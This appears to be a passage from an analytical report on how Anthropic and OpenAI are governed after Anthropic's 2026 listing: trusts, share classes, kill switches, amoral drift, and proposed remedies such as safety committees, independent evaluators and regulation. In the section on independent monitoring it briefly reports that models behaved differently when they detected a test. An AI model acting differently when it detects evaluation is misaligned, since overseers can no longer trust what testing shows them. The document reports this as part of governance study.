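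Anthropic's designers limited this danger with what Fried and Reiter call a kill switch. When they wrote, a supermajority of stockholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had chosen. Fried expects that trustees who know this will yield if investors strongly object, so they can influence the company's direction but "can't go too far". Anthropic's trustees also have less power because they choose only a majority of the board, and some board decisions need a supermajority. Fried concedes that nobody has tested the kill switch and that even well-behaved trustees can slow a fast-moving business. Still, he and Reiter expect any company that installs guardians in future to copy the switch.

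### How far two failures support the theory

Fried and Reiter found only three companies with guardians of this kind, and their theory rests on trouble at two of them. Ben & Jerry's had gone some twenty years without a public disaster before this one, and Unilever's shares may have fallen partly for unrelated reasons. OpenAI's investors had a terrible few days, but two years later the business was worth almost six times its pre-crisis valuation. The harm to OpenAI's mission is harder to assess. WilmerHale found that the board had not removed Altman over product safety, and nobody knows whether the researchers who left would have stayed if the board had never challenged him.

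Both groups of guardians also lost. Unilever overrode Ben & Jerry's directors, and OpenAI's staff forced its board to retreat. One could reasonably conclude that guardians need more power or better preparation, rather than a switch that makes them easier to defeat. Fried and Reiter have a good reply, at least for OpenAI. They argue that no legal document can stop researchers from quitting, so guardians who understand the limits of their power may achieve more than those who overestimate it.

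However, the kill switch gives trustees a reason to give in to investors, who could remove them for resisting, and this is what the usual critics fear. A trustee with no equity would lose only the post, so the threat might not deter one who believed that a release could kill people. But investors could then remove that trustee. The switch therefore reduces the risk that trustees do too much but increases the risk that they do too little. An investor in an ice-cream company could easily accept that tradeoff. It is harder for the public to accept when the product is a powerful AI model, because wrongly releasing a dangerous model could do far more harm than wrongly delaying a safe one, which wastes money and time.

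### What the listing changed

Anthropic's offering closed on 20 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced. Shortly beforehand the company had created special shares for its founders and employees, which left it with five classes of common stock:

| Class | Holders | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all Class A shares | Yes |
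| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No |

Stockholders with a general vote elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, so they can fill all three seats by themselves. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute this majority, and the founders keep it even if they give away almost all their other shares. According to the filing that Lichtenberg quotes, people who buy Class A stock should not normally expect their votes to change a result. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company and have no general vote.

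The founders' control has two exceptions. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders, who then decide the result. The share also lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board will then divide into three groups that serve three-year terms, so stockholders could not replace all their directors at one annual meeting.

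The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to give its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, a seat on that committee. The committee receives advance notice when the trustees choose a new trustee, which gives her an early chance to object but not a veto.

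### Who holds the kill switch now

In April 2026, Ofer Eldar of UC Berkeley and Mark Ørberg of Copenhagen Business School still described the switch much as Fried and Reiter had. Their Bloomberg Government article, *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters*, mentions a failsafe that lets sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders amend the trust and its powers.

After the listing, outside investors almost certainly cannot end the trust alone. If ending it takes a supermajority of the general vote, even a unanimous vote by investors would fail unless the founders joined them or were deadlocked, because all the Class A shares together have only 49.9%. The result could be different under a rule that counted each class separately or left out Class F. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

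The exact majority now required is unclear. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automatically checked reference page, lists approval by 75% of voting power as one of two ways to amend the trust before November 2025. Even if that figure is right, it is a poor guide to the current majority because the company has since created new classes of stock.

Some of the important terms have been hard for outsiders to check. In early October loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate that let stockholders override the trust against its will, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement that might bind the trustees when they elect directors was not public either. He thought the listing might make both documents public. Without them, an investor could not tell how easily others might end the trust, or how freely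 the trustees could choose directors.

The change weakens Fried and Reiter's argument that the switch protects investors. Trustees still have reason to avoid a fight they might lose, but the fight would now be with the founders and staff, whose work they are supposed to check. Founders who care about the mission may tolerate more caution than a pension fund would. But if the founders come to see the trustees as an obstacle, they need the support of employees, many of whom own stock that would gain from a quick release. Investors may regain influence when the Class F share lapses, though Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on.

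### What the controllers stand to gain

Eldar and Ørberg distinguish two kinds of for-profit company under nonprofit control. A socially oriented for-profit pursues the mission through its business, while an income-generating for-profit earns money that its owner spends on good causes. In their Bloomberg Government article, they put Anthropic in the first group because its trust supervises the company and takes no profits. They think OpenAI has become mainly an income generator, and compare it to Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, whose controlling foundations can spend money from a competitive business on charity. The OpenAI Foundation has announced a $25 billion commitment to health programmes, disease research and efforts to make society more resilient to AI.

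The Foundation's 26% stake gives it a direct interest in OpenAI's profits. If a three-month delay cost OpenAI $1 billion that it would otherwise have paid out to its owners, the Foundation would lose about $260 million for its charitable work. Anthropic's trust would lose nothing from a similar delay at Anthropic. The Foundation's directors would not personally receive the money, and OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to consider it on safety questions. But a director deciding whether something counts as a safety question would know that the answer could reduce funding for medical research. Eldar and Ørberg also point out that a board can defend a controversial Pentagon contract as a way to fund charity, an argument Anthropic's board could make less easily.

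The founders make the contrast less sharp. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion at that price. Anthropic has also put about 5% of its stock, a stake worth some $70 billion at the same price, into a Public Benefit Fund, so good causes also gain from its commercial success. Anthropic's trustees have no financial reason to favour a release, but the founders have a large one and can help to overrule them.

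### A disputed release

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. The founders want to release it, but the four directors the trust chose want three more months of testing. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule giving the board release decisions. But under Delaware law a board has general authority over the company's business, so the four could call a vote and order a delay, four to three. If the chief executive, Dario Amodei, ignored the order, they could try to dismiss him, unless that is one of the decisions that need a supermajority.

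The founders cannot vote these four directors out. They could replace the other three, but the new directors would still be outvoted four to three. Their best option would be to persuade one of the four to change sides. The trustees could respond by removing a director who wavered and electing another, though one seat requires additional approval.

According to loops, the trust had left one of its four board seats vacant since a director resigned in May 2026, and in October the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tied vote. If both were true when the board voted on the release, it would split three to three and Amodei could approve the release himself. The trustees' most useful precaution is therefore to keep all four seats filled.

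If the four held firm, the founders could ask employees to join them in overruling the trust. An ordinary change to a Delaware company's certificate starts with a board resolution, which the trust's directors could refuse to pass, so the founders would need a procedure that bypasses the board. The trustees could also ask a court to check that the vote followed the rules. A three-month delay might end before the votes were counted. The trust's directors therefore have a fair chance of postponing a release, but a much poorer chance of preventing it permanently if the founders and employees are determined.

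At OpenAI, the safety committee could order the delay on its own authority. The Foundation's board appoints and removes the committee's members, and investors could not vote to remove them. Altman sits on that board but has only one vote among several. The Foundation could also replace any PBC director who resisted. Opponents would have to persuade the Foundation's directors to change course or put enough pressure on them to force a reversal, as OpenAI's staff and Microsoft did to the board in November 2023.

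## Pressure from investors, staff and rivals, and the remedies scholars propose

OpenAI's directors had voting control in November 2023 but still yielded to pressure from their staff and Microsoft. Economists had already described how market pressure can weaken a company's social commitments, but they were considering a different kind of pressure.

### Why stockholders who value safety may still sell

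Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales set out the idea of amoral drift in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), a response to Milton Friedman's argument that companies should pursue only profit. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains, they replied that regulation never prevents every harm and that preventing a harm can be cheaper than repairing it. For instance, not burning coal is more efficient than removing the pollution from the air afterwards. Stockholders who care about such harms may want their company to avoid them, even if it earns a little less.

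A takeover can defeat those stockholders even if all of them feel the same way. In a hypothetical AI company with a million shares, 10,000 people own 100 shares each. A share is worth $100 while the company pays for safety testing and would be worth $110 if it stopped. A bidder that plans to stop the testing offers to buy any share for $105. If the bidder gets a majority, it will force the remaining stockholders to sell at the same price.

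Suppose that each stockholder would give up $2,000 to keep the testing. The bid offers her only $500 more than her shares are worth today, so she would refuse if the decision were hers alone. But the other 9,999 stockholders are deciding too, and she ends up with these sums:

| | Bid succeeds | Bid fails |
|---|---|---|
| She sells | $10,500 | $10,500 |
| She keeps her shares | $10,500 | $10,000 |

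Selling never leaves her with less money than keeping her shares, and it leaves her with $500 more if the bid fails. Keeping them protects the testing only if her 100 shares decide the result. If the chance of that is one in 10,000, refusing to sell is worth 20 cents to her, because she values the testing at $2,000. If she thinks the bid has an even chance of failing, selling is worth $250. So she sells, the other stockholders reason the same way, and each of them gains $500 but loses something worth $2,000. Hart and Zingales say that people act on their social concerns only as far as they feel responsible for the outcome, and that a small stockholder hardly feels responsible for a takeover.

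Directors can anticipate such a bid. The easiest way to keep their seats is to stop the testing themselves, which raises the share price to $110 and leaves the bidder with nothing to gain. Hart and Zingales add that boards often believe they have a duty to maximise the share price, so a company can drift even without a bid.

A founder can block the bid in advance. A charter clause can require the testing, but it gives little protection if the bidder's new majority can repeal it. Shares with extra votes let the founder refuse on everyone's behalf. A board that chooses its own successors, as many charitable foundations' boards do, leaves a buyer with shares but no control of the directors. PBC status alone is weaker than all of these except a repealable clause. *Drakes Landing* suggests that a PBC's directors may turn down a high price, but a bidder who buys most of the votes can replace them.

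A bidder could buy all the shares on offer at OpenAI or Anthropic and still not control the board, so the takeover that Hart and Zingales feared is close to impossible at either company for now.

### Pressure from people without votes

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* questions whether the founders focused on the wrong group. They took power from stockholders but left the company exposed to what the chapter calls "superstakeholders". A stakeholder is anyone affected by a company's decisions, such as an employee, a supplier or a neighbour, and reformers usually picture stakeholders as victims of profit-seeking. But staff and suppliers at an AI company often have a large claim on future profits, so they want what investors want. They also control things the company can't easily replace. The chapter predicts that their influence will probably cause both OpenAI and Anthropic to drift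 towards maximising profit.

Amazon and Google could put this kind of pressure on Anthropic because they supply it with computing power, although their shares carry no general vote. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its money on hand before the listing at $131 billion. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company then raised $81.3 billion from the listing and $26 billion from a private placement. These sums total about $238 billion, less than a third of the commitments, so most of the rest has to come from future revenue or new investors.

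These figures suggest that Anthropic can afford a short delay. A loss of $1 billion over three months would be less than half a per cent of that money. A long pause would be harder to afford, because the company would still have to pay for computing. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions, though Mowshowitz calculates that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes a good test for investors, which is whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target.

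The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026) describes the industry's circular financing, in which a technology company invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the investor's chips or data centres. A pause would hurt such an investor both as a stockholder and as a seller. Still, Anthropic is less exposed than OpenAI was in 2023, when OpenAI depended on Microsoft. Anthropic can use the rivalry between Amazon and Google as leverage, and both would be reluctant to lose so large a customer.

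The chapter's account of staff needs more qualification. Equity gives employees a reason to want a quick release, but many joined Anthropic because they feared what AI might do. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes tension between true believers in the mission, effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good it can) and people with hopes for the listing. Researchers who are hard to replace can threaten to leave over a reckless release as easily as over a cautious board. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive in their revolt, but a dispute about a specific danger might divide a workforce differently.

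### Weiss on the clash with startup financing

Gad Weiss, a fellow at NYU School of Law, reaches a similar conclusion in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* by comparing these companies with ordinary startups. He asks whether governments should encourage or even require such structures. To justify that, he argues, the structures have to change what companies decide, and they mustn't do more harm than good by keeping away the money and people that AI development needs. He thinks the best-known examples struggle to meet either condition.

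In an ordinary startup, the entrepreneurs, the investors or both have control, which helps people with different skills and appetites for risk trust one another. OpenAI and Anthropic gave much of that control to financially disinterested outsiders, whom Weiss calls "alignment stewards". But investors and entrepreneurs kept their informal power, because the startup still needs their capital, computing or knowledge. A steward may therefore give in to them while remaining loyal to the mission, and this may even be the right decision if the alternative is that a fairly careful company fails while less careful rivals carry on.

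Weiss also distinguishes conflicts of interest from incompetence. Managers may release a dangerous model because they want the revenue, or because they haven't noticed the danger. Outsiders with no equity help with conflicts of interest, but they may make incompetence worse, since they usually understand the product less well than the founders do.

His criticism of profit caps is more surprising. A cap does little to restrain a large technology company that invested to get early access to new models or to sell computing, because it can make its money through those channels. A cap may also make investors more impatient. Suppose that releasing a model now would make an investor's stake worth a certain $100 million. Spending a year on safety first would make it worth either $300 million or $40 million, with equal probability. An ordinary investor would expect $170 million from waiting and might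 agree to it. If a cap limits the stake to $100 million, waiting is worth

½ × $100 million + ½ × $40 million = $70 million,

and the investor will prefer the immediate release.

The evidence on cost is mixed. OpenAI gave up its caps in the 2025 restructuring, as one would expect from Weiss's argument, but Anthropic's trust did not stop it from raising record sums. Weiss claims that most AI startups could not bear the cost, which may well be true of a small company with no famous founders and no popular product. The claim is much less convincing for the few companies that build the most powerful models, which are the companies the public most needs to restrain.

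### Tallarita returns to the question

Roberto Tallarita applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies in 2023, when he warned that private governance could not replace public control of catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) interviewed him for the legal site Lawfare about Anthropic's prospectus, nine days before the shares began trading. They discussed the company's status as a public benefit corporation, its financially disinterested trustees and its classes of stock. They also asked how a safety commitment could last if keeping it would cost the company heavily.

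That was also Tallarita's central question in 2023, and Anthropic only partly meets his earlier standard that a company must constrain both investors and executives. The founders' votes constrain investors tightly, but several founders are also executives, so the same votes make the executives harder to constrain.

Independence alone did not satisfy him either, and the pay and tenure of Anthropic's trustees do not depend on whether they catch a dangerous release. But Anthropic comes closer than most companies to his hope that safety might become profitable, because it sells to customers who want a reliable supplier.

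### What Anthropic did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied safety tests to the capabilities of its models and included a promise to stop training if safety measures could not keep up. The company removed that promise on 24 February 2026. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Substack, the new version has a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic calls nonbinding, regular risk reports, and outside expert review in some cases.

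The essay presents this as the last step of a long retreat. Anthropic had already replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones in October 2024, and SaferAI, which grades AI developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and a year later to 1.7. The essay notes that every step came at a higher valuation, and that the last came in the month Anthropic raised $30 billion. This fits amoral drift, but the valuation rose so steadily that it would have been higher at each policy change whether the changes were strict or lax.

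The part that rivals played is a better reason to suspect drift. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow development unless the whole industry does. He also reads it as claiming that the business will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A company that cared only about profit would say this, but so might one that cared about safety and thought that stopping alone would hand the lead to someone less careful, so readers can't tell from public statements which kind of company Anthropic is.

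Conduct is more informative, but it is mixed. In the same week as the February change, Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, even though it risked being designated a "supply chain risk", which would act as a government blacklist. *Anthropic has solved alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites this refusal in rejecting the view that the company had sold out. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model in the spring.

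On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Amoral drift would lead a newly listed company to do the opposite. The delay was short, though, and smaller-scale research continued during it.

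No public record shows the trustees or the directors they chose forcing either decision. In February they could not have done so through the board alone, because trust-appointed directors became a majority only on 14 April, seven weeks after the change, as the business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes. The policy required the board to approve amendments in consultation with the trust, so both could have objected, but nobody has said publicly that they did. By October they had lost that majority through the vacancy that loops reported. Amodei, who runs the company, announced the November delay as the company's decision.

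The two decisions are therefore better evidence about Anthropic's leaders than about its structure. In February the company was able to withdraw a promise because nobody outside it had a right to enforce it. In November the leaders chose caution although no promise required it. The structure may still have helped in November, since founders who control the vote need not fear that disappointed stockholders will replace them. That control would also protect them if they decided to hurry.

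### A safety committee required by law

The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen propose requiring AI companies by law to have a safety committee on the board. This deals with the weakness that Anthropic exposed in February, because a company cannot repeal a statute when a commitment becomes inconvenient. The requirement would also cover companies such as Google, which have neither a trust nor a nonprofit above them. It partly answers Weiss's worry about cost, since investors could not escape it by moving their money to an American rival.

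Delaware's courts already push boards a little in this direction. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee and no regular process for overseeing food safety. But directors need only make a good-faith effort to monitor the main risks, and only stockholders can enforce that duty. A statute could require more, such as expert members and a right to stop a release.

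A committee's independence depends on the independence of the people who choose its members. If founders or investors appoint them, the law will ensure little more than that the committee meets. Even a well-chosen committee would face the informal pressure that Weiss describes, and it would know only what management and staff told it.

### Independent monitoring

Gadinis (2026) takes up that last problem in *Berkeley Law professor*, an article in Fortune. He thinks Anthropic's structure can shield its mission from the stock market but cannot fulfil it. For that, a company also has to choose principles, apply them openly, and monitor and report its own failures. He rates Anthropic highly on choosing principles, noting that two rivals adopted similar scaling policies within months of Anthropic's first, and thinks it has explained its decisions clearly. He sees monitoring as its weak point.

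Companies tend to hide failures. Gadinis cites scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, in which insiders knew what was wrong well before outsiders did. AI adds other difficulties, and Anthropic acknowledges several in its prospectus. Its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and it may come to understand its own processes less well as Claude writes most of its code. Under these conditions, even honest executives could accidentally mislead the board.

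An independent evaluator would give directors, trustees and regulators information that does not pass through the chief executive. This might have mattered at OpenAI, where Toner said that Altman had misinformed the directors about safety processes. An evaluator could also create commercial pressure for safety. Gadinis points out that Anthropic's biggest clients are businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, and that it sells them trust. If an evaluator published bad findings, those clients could leave.

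An evaluator can report a danger without having the power to stop it. If the company chooses and pays the evaluator and decides what to publish, it can also make the reports less useful. Commercial pressure doesn't address every risk either. A bank will care a great deal whether a model leaks its customers' data, but perhaps less whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

### Outside regulation

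The law professor Ann Lipton, quoted in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026), said that Anthropic's trust and founders together hold the real power over its governance. She said outsiders either trust them to balance society's interests properly or they don't.

Leo Strine, who wrote the Blue Bell opinion as Delaware's chief justice, has long argued against relying on directors' goodwill. In *The Dangers of Denial* (2015), an article about companies in general, he wrote that corporate law gives power to stockholders and that directors act accordingly. He concluded that people who want companies to treat workers, consumers or the environment better should seek laws that protect those groups, instead of urging directors to be good. OpenAI and Anthropic have reduced stockholders' power by limiting their votes, but Strine's conclusion still applies because the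 public has no vote in a trust or a foundation either.

Regulation is also the only one of these remedies that deals directly with rivals. If every developer must pass the same test before a release, a careful company loses less ground to its competitors, and researchers cannot escape the rule by moving to a rival. This fits Anthropic's position that slowing development has to be an industry-wide effort. A regulator could also act for people who own no stock, such as a small-business owner whom a criminal attacks with an AI model.

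Gadinis raises the main practical objection, that regulators understand the technology less well than its developers and lag far behind them. A law requiring independent evaluators to report to a public authority would narrow that gap. But it would not bind developers in other countries, and the companies it covered would have a great deal of money to lobby for weaker rules.
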